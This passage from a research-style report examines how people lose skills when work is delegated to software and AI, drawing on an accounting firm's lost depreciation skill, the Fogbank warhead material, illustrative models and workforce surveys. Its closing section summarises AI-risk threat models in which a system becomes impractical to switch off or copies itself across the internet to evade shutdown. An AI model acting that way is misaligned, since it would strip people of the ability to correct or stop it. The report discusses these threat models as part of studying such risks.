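3. The program rarely makes mistakes, so the people who use it stop worrying about the work.
4. They stop following the steps, learning the rules and checking the results.
5. Their skill fades, but nobody notices because nobody needs it.
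6. Doing the work by hand would now be harder than it was at the start, so they have even more reason to use the program. This closes a reinforcing loop.

The managers created a second reinforcing loop. The program made the unit more productive, so they saw no reason to insist on training. They encouraged accountants to attend outside courses but did not require it, and nobody tested what the accountants knew.

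On this account, the program's strengths made the problem worse. The accountants trusted it because it was reliable and could handle complicated cases. Its explanations may also have reassured them without being read, because they knew they could look things up if they needed to. Bainbridge had argued that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in operator training, but AccComp did the opposite.

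The evidence for the two loops is much weaker than the evidence that something went wrong. The researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had lost the skill themselves. They first visited in November 2016, after the program had gone, so they relied on people's memories of working with it. Nobody had tested the accountants before, during or after those years, and the researchers can't say when the skill faded. The changeover was also badly planned, and even skilled accountants might have made some of the errors if nobody had told them which steps the program had been doing.

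### Relearning the work

The accountants asked AccComp to add automatic fixed-asset functions to the new system. The managers refused at first because they thought accountants should have the skill themselves. The unit's director, who knew the subject well, was taken aback when an accountant, asked where a figure came from, said the program's report.

The accountants could still open old client files in an offline version of the program. They extracted its Excel forms and worked out its method from the results, which let them solve the simpler cases. They also studied the program's manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the law. AccComp ran workshops on example cases and sent accountants on courses, this time making attendance compulsory. It also had them write manuals for future use.

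The accountants' skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after they lost the program. One said the process became clearer as she learned, and she no longer had to keep checking the instructions. AccComp later tried to automate some of the repetitive work again, but wanted its teams to keep the knowledge themselves.

The accounting manager in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) still considers the software highly beneficial and thinks complacency caught his team off guard. He may be right about the benefit, since the program saved the accountants time for seven years and relearning the work took perhaps two hard years. But the paper gives no figures for the hours saved, the consultants' fees or the damage to clients' trust, so nobody outside the firm can tell whether it gained overall.

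### Fogbank

Fogbank is a material in the W76, a warhead that the US Navy carries on submarine-launched missiles. Its composition and function are secret. The government made it in the 1980s and closed the production facilities in the 1990s. Automation played no part in this, but the case shows what relearning a skill involves after the people who had it have gone.

In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US warheads, began planning to refurbish the W76 and needed Fogbank again. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, NNSA had kept few records of how it made Fogbank, and almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. NNSA had also dismantled the production facilities at its Y-12 plant in Tennessee, except for a small pilot plant. Staff reconstructed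 the process from historical records, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*.

NNSA recognised from the start that this was one of the biggest risks to the programme. It made a plan with three parts, none of which went as intended:

| Plan | What happened |
|---|---|
| Open a new Fogbank facility by March 2005, which would leave two years to perfect the process | It opened about a year late, because the schedule was unrealistic and NNSA and its contractor disagreed about safety rules |
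| Practise in the pilot plant in the meantime | Work stopped in 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other warheads. It resumed in 2004, but staff did less than planned |
| Develop a substitute that was easier to make | NNSA dropped the idea in 2000 and returned to it only in 2007 |

In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems with the final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. The Navy had to replace ageing parts in its old warheads while it waited.

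The Fogbank problems cost $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million fixing production and $23 million developing the substitute. The other $24 million kept Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles the warheads, on standby for a year, partly so that its technicians would keep their skills. The total was about 2% of the programme's estimated cost of $3.1 billion, so for a wealthy government the delay was probably the greater harm.

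GAO blamed the delay mainly on management. The warhead was delayed by almost exactly as long as the facility was late in opening, and the warhead's programme manager had no authority over the facility's construction. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, concluded from GAO's findings that poor planning mattered at least as much as the lack of trained staff. NNSA gave more weight to the lost expertise, saying in an account published by the Center that retirements had made it harder to rebuild the capability.

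The two explanations overlap. NNSA needed two years of trial production because of the lost knowledge, and poor management used up one of those years. The management problems also involved a second lost skill. The Fogbank facility was Y-12's first new manufacturing facility in 30 years, and GAO thought a lack of recent experience in running such projects and applying safety rules had made problems more likely.

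Overconfidence contributed too. In its review of the earlier W87 warhead refurbishment, NNSA had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again". In 2000 it made that assumption about Fogbank and gave up on the substitute. The Navy also preferred the original material, which had a track record in nuclear tests, because computer models were not yet good enough to show that the substitute would behave the same way.

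NNSA says it has since solved the problems and that the new Fogbank is at least as good as the original. The agency is judging its own product, but it did produce the material.

The same audit describes how NNSA worked around a missing capability on another weapon, the B61 bomb. NNSA no longer made a plastic that the bomb needed and could not make a replacement that worked in all conditions. The military then dropped the requirement that had ruled out the original plastic, and NNSA recovered enough of it from bombs it was dismantling. An organisation that has lost a skill can sometimes change its requirements or use old stock, but neither restores the skill, and the stock eventually runs out.

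### Why both organisations could relearn

AccComp and NNSA both still had sources to relearn from. AccComp had its old files, the program's maker and managers who knew the subject. NNSA had some records and a pilot plant, which it used to discover that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the material. Both also had a compelling reason to relearn, because AccComp's clients needed correct accounts and the Navy needed warheads.

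These two cases can't show how often lost skills return. Researchers and auditors notice a lost skill when an organisation suddenly needs it and struggles. If an organisation loses a skill and permanently outsources the work, there is usually no crisis to investigate.

Relearning also depended on practice. AccComp's accountants would have preferred another program, and they relearned the work because their managers did not give them one. If the managers had provided one, the loss could have lasted indefinitely, as a small model shows.

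### How a loss can become permanent: an invented model

The numbers in this model are invented for illustration and do not describe any real organisation. Let *s* be people's unassisted skill, from 0 (nobody can do the work) to 1 (everybody does it as well as possible). Let *a* be the share of the work they delegate to AI. Each year skill changes by:

0.5 × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *s*) − 0.1 × *s*

The first part is learning. People learn from the work they do themselves, 1 − *a*, and have more to learn when they know less. The second part is forgetting, which removes a tenth of their skill each year. For an organisation, it could also represent skilled people retiring.

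Skill settles where learning and forgetting are equal, which happens at *s* = 5(1 − *a*) ÷ (5(1 − *a*) + 1). If people always delegate the same share, they end up here:

| Share delegated | Skill settles at |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.83 |
| 20% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0 |

With these numbers, people can delegate half their work and lose little skill, but they lose much more if they also give up the last few tasks. The loss is reversible, and if people who have been delegating 90% of their work go back to delegating 20%, their skill returns to 0.80.

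A tipping point is a level beyond which a decline reinforces itself and does not reverse when the original pressure ends. The model has one only if people's skill affects how much they delegate. Suppose people delegate 20% of their work when their skill is above 0.5, because they trust themselves to do the rest, and 90% when it is lower. Skill can then settle at 0.80 or 0.33, depending on where it starts.

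Now suppose that an employer, wanting to save money, makes skilled people delegate 90% for a few years and then lets them choose again:

| Year | Skill if the employer stops after 6 years | Skill if the employer stops after 7 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

If the employer's policy ends after six years, people still feel able to do most of the work themselves, and practice restores their skill. If it ends after seven, their skill has fallen just below 0.5, so they choose to keep delegating 90% of the work, and their skill drifts down towards 0.33. The outcomes differ even though nothing dramatic happens in the seventh year.

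The higher level can also disappear without any such policy. If AI improves and skilled people choose to delegate 79% of their work, their skill settles at 0.51. If they delegate 81%, their skill slips below 0.5, they start to delegate 90%, and their skill falls to 0.33. Lowering the share that skilled people choose to delegate back to 79% would not help, because everyone's skill would already be below 0.5 and they would keep delegating 90%.

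Even so, the loss is permanent only if people are left to choose how much of the work they do themselves. If the employer in this model made them do 80% of it for a year, their skill would rise from 0.33 to 0.57, and they would then carry on by choice. AccComp's managers did something similar when they refused to replace the program. But for that year, people who start with a third of full skill would be doing most of the work, which may be tolerable in an accounts department but not in a hospital.

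In the model, people also relearn too easily, because they learn equally fast whether or not anyone is left to teach them. Suppose instead that the learning rate shrinks with the skill that remains, so that the 0.5 in the formula becomes 0.5 × *s*. When people delegate 20%, skill settles at 0.75, and when they delegate 90%, it declines to zero over decades. If it has fallen to 0.05 and people go back to doing 80% of the work themselves, they need 12 years to climb above 0.5, compared with two in the first version. At exactly zero they cannot recover. In reality people can also learn from records and experiments, as NNSA did with Fogbank, but that takes longer than asking a colleague.

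### A published model of people and AI

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, apply a more elaborate version of this idea to general mental ability. They divide it into fluid intelligence, the ability to reason in unfamiliar situations, and crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills that people acquire through learning. Psychologists who study ageing already use equations that link the two. With rounded numbers, and with *X* for reasoning, *Y* for knowledge and no AI, the equations are:

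Yearly change in *X* = 8.37 − 0.244*X* + 0.125*Y*

Yearly change in *Y* = 2.13 − 0.155*Y* + 0.161*X*

Each ability fades in proportion to its own level, and each supports the other, since reasoning helps people learn and knowledge helps them reason. Reasoning settles at 87.7 and knowledge at 104.5, on a scale like that of IQ tests, where 100 is average. The researchers chose the numbers to give a plausible path from age 20 to 60, rather than estimating them from data on particular people.

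AI enters the equations by changing the four numbers that multiply *X* and *Y*. The size of the change depends on *R*, the ratio of machine ability to human ability, through the formula *R*⁴ ÷ (*R*⁴ + 1). This is close to zero when machines are much weaker than people, one half when they are equal, and close to one when machines are much stronger. The researchers estimated *R* at 0.54 from a leading AI model's benchmark scores, which gives about 8% of AI's maximum effect.

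The sign and size of that maximum effect are assumptions. If AI strengthens all the links, people end up more capable, and if it weakens them, people end up less capable. The researchers also looked at mixed cases. In the one below, AI at full strength makes reasoning fade 50% faster but also increases how much reasoning adds to knowledge:

| Increase in what reasoning adds to knowledge, at AI's full strength | Long-run change in reasoning | Long-run change in knowledge |
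|---|---|---|
| 25% | −5.8 points | −4.1 points |
| 70% | −2.1 points | +3.4 points |
| 120% | +2.3 points | +12.2 points |

The stable level can disappear if AI weakens what reasoning adds to knowledge. People who let AI do their thinking might, for example, learn less from each problem they meet. They know less, so they reason less well, and as their ability falls relative to the machine's, AI weakens the link further. In the model, part of machine ability rises and falls with people's own abilities, and part does not depend on them. In the model's main example, the stable level disappears (a saddle-node bifurcation) once the independent part reaches about 12 points, on a scale where 100 is a well-educated adult. Beyond that, knowledge and reasoning both keep falling, and there is no positive level of knowledge at which the fall stops.

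The result requires a strong assumption. If AI weakens only the link from reasoning to knowledge, its full-strength effect must be at least 1.23 times the size of that link, so with a sufficiently powerful AI, reasoning would reduce people's knowledge. In the main example, it is 1.5 times. If AI weakens only the link from knowledge to reasoning, the effect must be at least 2.6 times the size of the link. These thresholds also change with the constant in the knowledge equation, which represents learning that does not depend on reasoning.

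The collapse also happens far outside the range for which the researchers chose their parameter values. Solving the equations with the published values puts knowledge at about 33 points when the stable level disappears, down from 104.5, and hardly anyone scores that low on an IQ test. Under other assumptions, the equations produce a 31.5-year cycle in which reasoning swings between about 9 and 43 points. The researchers present this cycle as a mathematical possibility, and it is hard to imagine a working population to which it could apply.

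Jolakoski and colleagues describe irreversible decline caused by AI as a hypothesis and an open empirical question, and say they know of no record that follows people's abilities over years of sustained AI use. Their model describes a single typical person, and they varied the strength of AI's effects instead of estimating it. The model also puts people and machines on one scale of ability, which may not be possible.

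The model is also only indirectly relevant to fallback competence. An accountant can forget how to record depreciation without becoming less intelligent, and could still relearn it. A decline in general reasoning would be worse because it would make every skill harder to relearn, but the trials and cases so far concern particular tasks.

In the researchers' model, people take longer and longer to recover from small setbacks close to the point where the stable level disappears. Slow recovery could therefore serve as a warning sign, though the researchers say a model would first have to include random variation and differences between people.

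### What nobody has measured

Both models have a tipping point only because less skilled people rely more on AI or are harmed more by it. The evidence for this is mixed. At AccComp, people relied on the program more as they knew less. Among the Canadian endoscopists interviewed by Barkun and colleagues, those early in their careers relied on the software most. But the most skilled customer-support agents in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study followed more of the AI's suggestions over time, and many of METR's experienced developers were reluctant to work without AI. If skilled people delegate as much as everyone else, there is no second level at which skill could get stuck, and any decline would be gradual and reversible, though it could still be large.

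Several other quantities are also unknown:

| Quantity | Why it matters | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| How fast people lose a skill while supervising AI | It sets the rate of forgetting | Tatel measured people who had stopped using physical skills, mostly for less than a few months |
| How fast they regain it | It sets the rate of learning | AccComp's accountants needed about two years, but nobody tested them |
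| How much people delegate at each level of skill | It decides whether there is a tipping point | No known study has followed both in the same people for years |
| How much relearning depends on skilled colleagues | It could turn two years of recovery into twelve | AccComp and Fogbank suggest that it matters, but give no rate |
| How AI use changes reasoning and knowledge over years | It decides whether Jolakoski's equations give growth or decline | Jolakoski and colleagues know of no long-term record |

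The ratio of the forgetting rate to the learning rate determines how much work people can safely delegate. In the first invented model, skilled people tip into decline when they delegate more than 1 minus that ratio, which is 1 − 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 80%. If people forgot twice as fast, the limit would be 60%. If they forgot five times as fast, no share would be safe, because even people who delegated nothing would settle at a skill level of 0.5. Tatel's results suggest that some physical skills fade much faster than a tenth a year, but people may relearn them faster too.

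An employer therefore can't use either model to decide how much work people can safely delegate to AI. Jolakoski and colleagues suggest tracking, over several years, how AI changes the abilities of professionals or students who work with it. To estimate the level at which delegation becomes dangerous in a particular job, researchers would also have to record how much work each person delegates and test them regularly with the AI switched off.

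## Measuring whether a society could still work without AI

Whether a society could still work without AI is easier to measure for one essential service at a time, such as emergency care, electricity or benefit payments, where an interruption would soon harm people. Nurses, grid engineers, payroll clerks and other workers do not share a single fallback skill that anyone could test, and some groups might cope well without AI while others could not cope at all.

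For each service, four quantities matter:

| Quantity | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Unassisted performance | How much acceptable work one person does in a day with the AI off, compared with people who did the same work before AI |
| Number of people | How many people can do the work unassisted and are available to do it |
| Endurance | How many days or weeks they could keep it up |
| Rebuilding time | How long it would take to train or hire the people who are missing |

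Measures of unassisted performance have to cover accuracy as well as speed. A clerk who decides claims as fast as ever but now gets a tenth of them wrong has lost competence.

### An office that tripled its output

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office had 40 staff who decided 100 benefit claims a day, or 2.5 each. After adopting AI, it has 25 staff who decide 300 claims a day. With the AI off, they work at 80% of the old speed, or two claims a day each, so together they decide 50. That is half of what the office managed before AI and a sixth of what it manages now.

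| | Before AI | Now | Capacity left, as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted claims per person per day | 2.5 | 2 | 80% |
| Staff | 40 | 25 | 62.5% |
| Claims to decide each day | 100 | 300 | 33% |

Multiplying the first two shares gives a half, and multiplying all three gives a sixth. Fixing one of the three losses leaves the others. If the staff had kept all their skill, they would decide only 62 or 63 claims a day. If the office had kept all 40 people but their skill had slipped to 80%, they would decide 80 a day. Even 40 people with full skill would leave two-thirds of today's claims undecided, because the office now takes on three times as much work. A manager who tested only the staff's skill would find a 20% drop and might conclude that the office could cope.

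The higher volume matters more if the extra claims are urgent. If only 40 of the 300 are urgent, 25 people can decide them all by hand and let the rest wait, as Irish hospitals did with outpatient appointments. If 100 are urgent, the same 25 people can decide only half of them each day.

The answer also depends on how long the staff would have to keep up the work. If they worked 12 hours a day instead of eight, they might decide 75 claims, but probably not for many weeks.

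How quickly the office could rebuild depends on how many skilled people are left to teach. It would need 120 people to decide 300 claims a day at the old speed. Suppose each skilled person can train one recruit at a time, training takes six months, and recruits can then train others. The office would grow from 25 skilled people to 50, then to 100, and would reach 120 after 18 months. If only five people still knew the work, it would take 30 months. Both figures are optimistic, since people who are teaching decide fewer claims.

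### Why output figures hide the decline

While the AI runs, this office decides 300 claims a day regardless of whether its staff could do 80% of their old work unaided or none of it. Output per person has risen from 2.5 to 12, so the usual productivity statistics show a large improvement. Kevin Crowston told Lenharo that people can perform well because they are "borrowing skills from the AI". *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) similarly accepts that a person and an AI together are often more capable, but treats the possible decline of the person alone as a separate claim with much thinner evidence.

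Error rates can also hide a decline in people's ability to catch mistakes. Suppose the AI gets 2% of claims wrong and staff catch 90% of those mistakes, so 0.2% of claims go out wrong. A few years later the AI gets only 0.4% wrong, but the staff have stopped looking closely and catch half. The office's quality reports still show 0.2% of claims going out wrong. The decline would become visible only if the AI got worse, for instance after a faulty update.

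### Tests, drills and outages

The most direct way to measure unassisted performance is to switch the AI off and test people. The test should be part of people's normal duties, as it was for Haslbeck's pilots, and should come as a surprise, as the FAA advises. If testing on live work would put patients at risk, doctors could read stored scans with known results instead.

A single worker's score is usually not very informative. A hospital would need about 800 unassisted colonoscopies before adopting AI and another 800 afterwards to have an 80% chance of finding a fall in the detection rate from 28% to 22%, by the standard formula for comparing two rates. A doctor may take years to do that many, so hospitals would have to pool their results.

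Testing the same people repeatedly creates another problem, because their scores can change as they age or get used to the test. Jolakoski and colleagues cite simulations in which familiarity with the test had no effect, but an analysis that ignored differences between generations appeared to find one. When researchers allowed for familiarity very flexibly, they became much less able to detect the effect of age. An employer who wants to isolate the effect of AI therefore needs a comparison group, which becomes harder to find as more people use AI.

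A drill tests the whole service, including whether staff can find the phone list and whether anyone knows who may turn the system off. In the invented office, a one-day drill would show the 50 claims directly, without separate estimates of skill and headcount. But a one-day drill reveals little about endurance, and people who know the date will prepare. A government department could run a more realistic test by making one regional office in ten work without AI for a week, with little notice, and choosing different offices each time.

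Observing real outages costs nothing extra, but the records usually don't show how quickly people recovered without the system. The recovery time that reflects fallback competence runs from the system's failure until people are again providing an acceptable service by hand. In Ukraine it was at most six hours. In Ireland the well-documented dates are those on which the computers came back, and nobody can say exactly when care became acceptable again. Most AI outages are also too short for people to settle into working by hand.

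### Adult literacy and numeracy before AI

Some skills already have a national baseline. The Survey of Adult Skills, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tests literacy and numeracy in people aged 16 to 65. According to *The methodology of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills*, people take the test on the interviewer's tablet with no time limit. The interviewer stays with them but is not supposed to help, so the scores are a reasonable measure of what people can do without AI.

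Twenty-seven countries and regions have taken part in both rounds of the survey, most of them in 2011–12 and 2022–23. The OECD's *How adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* reports that literacy rose in two, stayed about the same in 14 and fell in 11. Numeracy rose in eight, stayed about the same in 12 and fell in seven. The country figures below also draw on the OECD's summary, *Survey of Adult Skills 2023 Insights and Interpretations* (2024).

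| Country | Change in literacy (points) | Change in numeracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | +15 | +17 |
| Singapore | −3 | +17 |
| France | −7 | +3 |
| United States | −12 | −7 |
| Korea | −23 | −10 |
| Lithuania | −28 | −22 |
| Poland | −31 | −21 |

The OECD calls losses of more than 20 literacy points among ageing adults substantial, so the falls at the bottom of the table are large. The OECD advises caution about the results for Poland, where many people answered in unusual patterns. The small changes in Singapore's literacy and France's numeracy are not statistically significant.

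AI can have had almost nothing to do with these changes, which took place over a decade. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when the second round was already under way. Singapore, for example, collected its data from September 2022 to April 2023, according to *About International Survey of Adult Skills*, a page from the country's Institute for Adult Learning.

Ageing and migration explain part of the change in some countries. The OECD recalculated the 2023 results as if each country still had its earlier mix of ages, sexes and immigrants. Austria's fall in literacy then shrank from 11.9 points to 5.6 and was no longer statistically significant. The adjustment made only a modest difference in most countries. Most of the literacy decline was among the lowest scorers, so the gap between high and low scorers widened.

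Americans' literacy was already falling before AI, so another 12-point drop by the early 2030s wouldn't by itself show that AI had an effect. Researchers would need to see whether the decline had sped up, and ideally whether it had sped up more in countries or occupations that used AI heavily. The 2012 and 2023 problem-solving results can't be used to measure a trend, because the two rounds tested different skills under that name.

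Literacy and numeracy are also only a foundation for most work. A surgeon or an electrician could keep the same scores and still lose the skills that patients or customers depend on. The survey measures average unassisted performance in two general skills, but not how many people can run a particular service, how long they could do it, or how quickly others could learn.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

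The best recent evidence about the number of people comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, a US payroll company, on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could take on, and split them into five groups.

They found no widespread loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups had fallen by about 11% since November 2022, while employment in the other three had grown by about 10%. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation gave a 15% gap a year earlier. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

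Employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them. Where people mostly use it to help with a task, employment was flat or rising, especially among older workers.

Whether AI caused this is disputed. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022. Others have pointed to remote work, or to falling demand for graduates generally. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing the most and least exposed occupations while holding other differences constant:

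| What the comparison holds constant | Change in employment at ages 22–25, most exposed fifth relative to least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points (p < 0.10) |
| All three | −8.0 points (not significant) |

Interest rates look like a weak explanation on these figures. Construction, for instance, is sensitive to them but hardly exposed to AI. But the measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected office jobs. The role of remote work is less settled, because a study by Lambert and Schindler, based on online profiles and job advertisements, found that it accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI.

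Holding education constant halves the gap, but it is unclear why. AI may be reducing the demand for what young graduates know, in which case the smaller estimate misses part of AI's effect. Or the market for graduates may have weakened for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, and the larger estimate would then overstate AI's effect.

The timing gives some support to both sides. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs by mid-2020. It has since fallen about 30 points, and the first 13 only reversed that rise. But the fall continued for more than three years after the gap had returned to its 2018–2019 level, which a simple return to normal would not explain. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, says other researchers have found similar falls in hiring in the United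 States and Britain, beginning in 2022.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell 2.2 points behind the least exposed between 2022 and 2024 (confidence interval: 5.5 behind to 1.1 ahead). The payroll data put the difference at 13.2 points over the same period. Those data come from ADP, whose customers tend to be large firms, and the sample overrepresents exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add in *No Widespread Displacement* that the two sources disagree most in education, health care and public administration. Many essential services belong to those sectors, so the payroll figures are least reliable for the work where fallback matters most.

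The finding is evidence about how many people could do the work without AI and how long it would take to rebuild that capacity, but not about how skilled those people are. Experienced workers are still in their jobs, so a country could call on nearly as many of them this year as before. But fewer beginners now means fewer experienced people later. Suppose people stay in an occupation for 40 years and it takes on a fifth fewer recruits each year for ten years. The total workforce would be only 5% smaller, which few people would notice, but there would be a fifth fewer workers with under ten years' experience, the group that would normally replace those about to retire. Even the young people who still get hired may do their practice tasks with AI from the start.

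### What surveys of confidence can show

Surveys are cheap to repeat, and several now ask professionals about losing skills. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports that 77% of US physicians feared skill loss (the figure cited in the discussion of colonoscopy), as did 70% of nurses and 68% of patients. Wolters Kluwer sells clinical software and reference works, and its survey asked about opinions, not performance.

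Survey answers about losing skills to AI depend heavily on the wording. EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* reports that in the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 88% of doctors were at least mildly concerned about losing skills to AI, and 70% were somewhat or very concerned about medical students and trainees. Another 2026 report, summarised by the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging, found that only 39% of clinicians were concerned about over-reliance and a loss of skill. The gap of almost 50 points must come from differences in who answered and what they were asked.

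Asking the same questions every year would at least ensure that changes in the answers didn't come from changes in wording. The AMA runs its survey regularly, and AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results* reports that the share of physicians using AI rose from 38% in 2023 to more than 81% in 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients* reports that daily use rose from 10% to 38% in one year. These figures show how many people could be affected, but not whether anyone's skill has changed, and worry could rise simply because use has risen.

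Workers' confidence in their skills is also a poor measure of whether they could work without AI. CXM's *Worker Confidence Fell for the First Time in Three Years* reports on a survey by the recruitment company ManpowerGroup of more than 13,000 workers in 19 countries, in which 89% were confident in their existing skills and 64% in using AI and other new technology. But someone who uses AI every day may count what they do with it as an existing skill.

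A small German study, *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026), compared confidence with results among students and staff at one university campus. It surveyed 21, 36 and 23 people in three rounds over six months and gave them four maths problems of increasing difficulty. The share using AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. The hardest problem asked people to maximise a profit within certain limits, and 48% of answers to it in the last round were correct.

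The paper gives the share who thought their answer was right as 94% in one place, but the gap it reports elsewhere implies about 82%. Both are far above 48%, but the comparison is rough because only people who had used ChatGPT rated their confidence. The study also can't show that AI use made anyone overconfident, because participants joined and left between rounds and there was no control group. It measured how well people judge work they did with AI, not how well they would work without it.

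The accountants at AccComp were just as mistaken about work they had done without their program. Self-reports can show how much work people delegate, whether they still practise, and whether they would be willing to go back to doing it by hand, but only testing them can show whether they are able to.

### Slow recovery as a warning sign

A test shows how much skill people have, but not how close they are to a tipping point. The time they take to recover from a small setback might show that. The idea comes from the mathematics of systems that settle at a stable level. After a small disturbance, such a system returns to its level, but it returns more slowly when it is closer to losing that level altogether.

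The invented model of skill and delegation can show this with one change. As before, skill *s* runs from 0 to 1, people delegate a share *a* of their work, and each year skill changes by 0.5 × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *s*) − 0.1 × *s*. Now suppose that the share of work people do themselves, 1 − *a*, equals their skill minus a number *c*, which stands for how strongly AI tempts them to hand work over. If their skill is below *c*, they delegate everything. Skill then settles here:

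| Pull of AI (*c*) | Share delegated | Skill settles at | Time to make up half of a small setback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.80 | 1.7 years |
| 0.10 | 33% | 0.77 | 2.2 years |
| 0.20 | 48% | 0.72 | 3.1 years |
| 0.30 | 70% | 0.60 | 13.9 years |
| 0.31 | 100% | 0 | Never |

As the pull of AI rises from 0 to 0.30, skill declines by a quarter and recovery takes eight times as long. An employer who looked only at skill would see a moderate decline just before skill was lost completely. At 0.30, if a setback pushed skill below 0.50, it would keep falling instead of recovering.

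A setback here means a dip in people's unassisted skill, for example after several experienced colleagues leave at once or a team relies on AI more than usual during a busy year. The time a service needs to recover from an outage is a separate matter, because it could lengthen with fewer staff or more complicated software even if skill didn't change.

To use the warning sign, researchers would need:

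- scores from the same kind of unassisted test, at regular intervals, for people in the same job
- the date and size of each setback
- several setbacks, since one slow recovery may be chance
- a record of how much work people delegated and how busy they were

If setbacks are small and frequent, researchers don't have to identify each one, because when recovery is slow, a low score in one year tends to be followed by another. In the model, the correlation between skill in consecutive years would rise from 0.67 when AI has no pull to 0.95 when *c* is 0.30. But twenty yearly tests would barely be enough to tell these values apart, and by then it could be too late. Researchers could save time by comparing many similar offices in the same year to see whether those that delegate more recover more slowly.

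Slower recovery can also be a false alarm or fail to appear before a tipping point. In the original version of the model, where people always delegate the same share of work, recovery slows as that share rises because they practise less, but there is no tipping point. In the version where people suddenly delegate much more once their skill drops below 0.5, half of a small setback still disappears within about 3.5 years, even just before the tipping point. If people abandon manual work abruptly, for example because a manager closes the manual desk, recovery times would give little warning.

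Jolakoski and colleagues found the same slowing in their model but did not test it on measurements of people's skills. One of the longer AI studies they cite followed 54 adults through three 20-minute essay sessions over four months, which is too short to show a recovery that takes years.

### Who collects the data

Airlines come closest to measuring unassisted performance, through pilots' regular licence checks, although the 2016 audit found gaps in how the FAA monitored manual skills. Endoscopists' detection rates could serve the same purpose, but the European society advises hospitals to track them and does not require it.

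National data are patchier. The Survey of Adult Skills covers 31 countries and regions but runs only about once a decade. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say Stanford's Digital Economy Lab plans to update the payroll figures monthly on a public dashboard. This would quickly show changes in the number of young workers, but only at firms that use ADP. Professional registers list who is licensed to practise, but many of those people may not have done the work unaided for years.

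It is unclear whether any government measures all four quantities for an essential service that now depends on AI. Armies, nuclear plants and electricity companies may have unpublished drill results, so a lack of public figures doesn't prove that none exist.

The pre-AI baseline is the most urgent of these data to collect. Drills and counts of trained staff will be just as informative in five years, but nobody can go back and test how well doctors worked before they had AI. Four in five US physicians already use it. The group left for comparison is shrinking, and doctors who still avoid AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

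## Whether people should be the backup

Testing whether people can work without AI costs money, and keeping them in practice costs more. Some writers on AI risk think the expense is necessary because a society can switch a system off only if people can still do the work without it. The three main objections are that losing old skills is normal, that a second machine is a better backup than an unpractised person, and that people could never handle the volume of work AI now does.

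### The switch-off argument

Suppose engineers discover that the AI running a country's power grid has a dangerous fault. They can shut the AI down in a minute. But if nobody can run the grid without it, shutting it down would cause a blackout, and the government may prefer to keep using it despite the fault.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes an early version of this argument. People who hand tasks over to AI may eventually lack the skills to do them, and shutting it down could then be disruptive and "potentially impossible". People with a stake in the AI would also resist. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the point to AI built into power grids, communication networks and the financial system, where a shutdown might disrupt civilisation itself. It adds that a shutdown could fail for reasons unrelated to skill, such as an AI copying itself across the internet.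 Keeping people in practice makes it easier to do without a system, but doesn't help if the system can't be shut down.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish between systems that people can stop in principle and those they can stop in practice, which requires a workable alternative. They suggest providing one through independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested transitions. They don't treat all delegation as dangerous, because people may still be able to take back important decisions or replace the system.

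*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how dependence on AI could deepen without anyone intending it, though it does not make the switch-off argument itself. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. States that live on oil revenue need their taxpayers less, and tend to be less accountable to them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI did most of the work, the pressure to serve people would weaken everywhere. Firms that kept strict human oversight would lose business to rivals that did not. Employers and workers would also stop investing in a skill once they expected a machine to take it over, so the skill could decline before the machine arrived. The fall in hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI is consistent with this, but it could have other causes.

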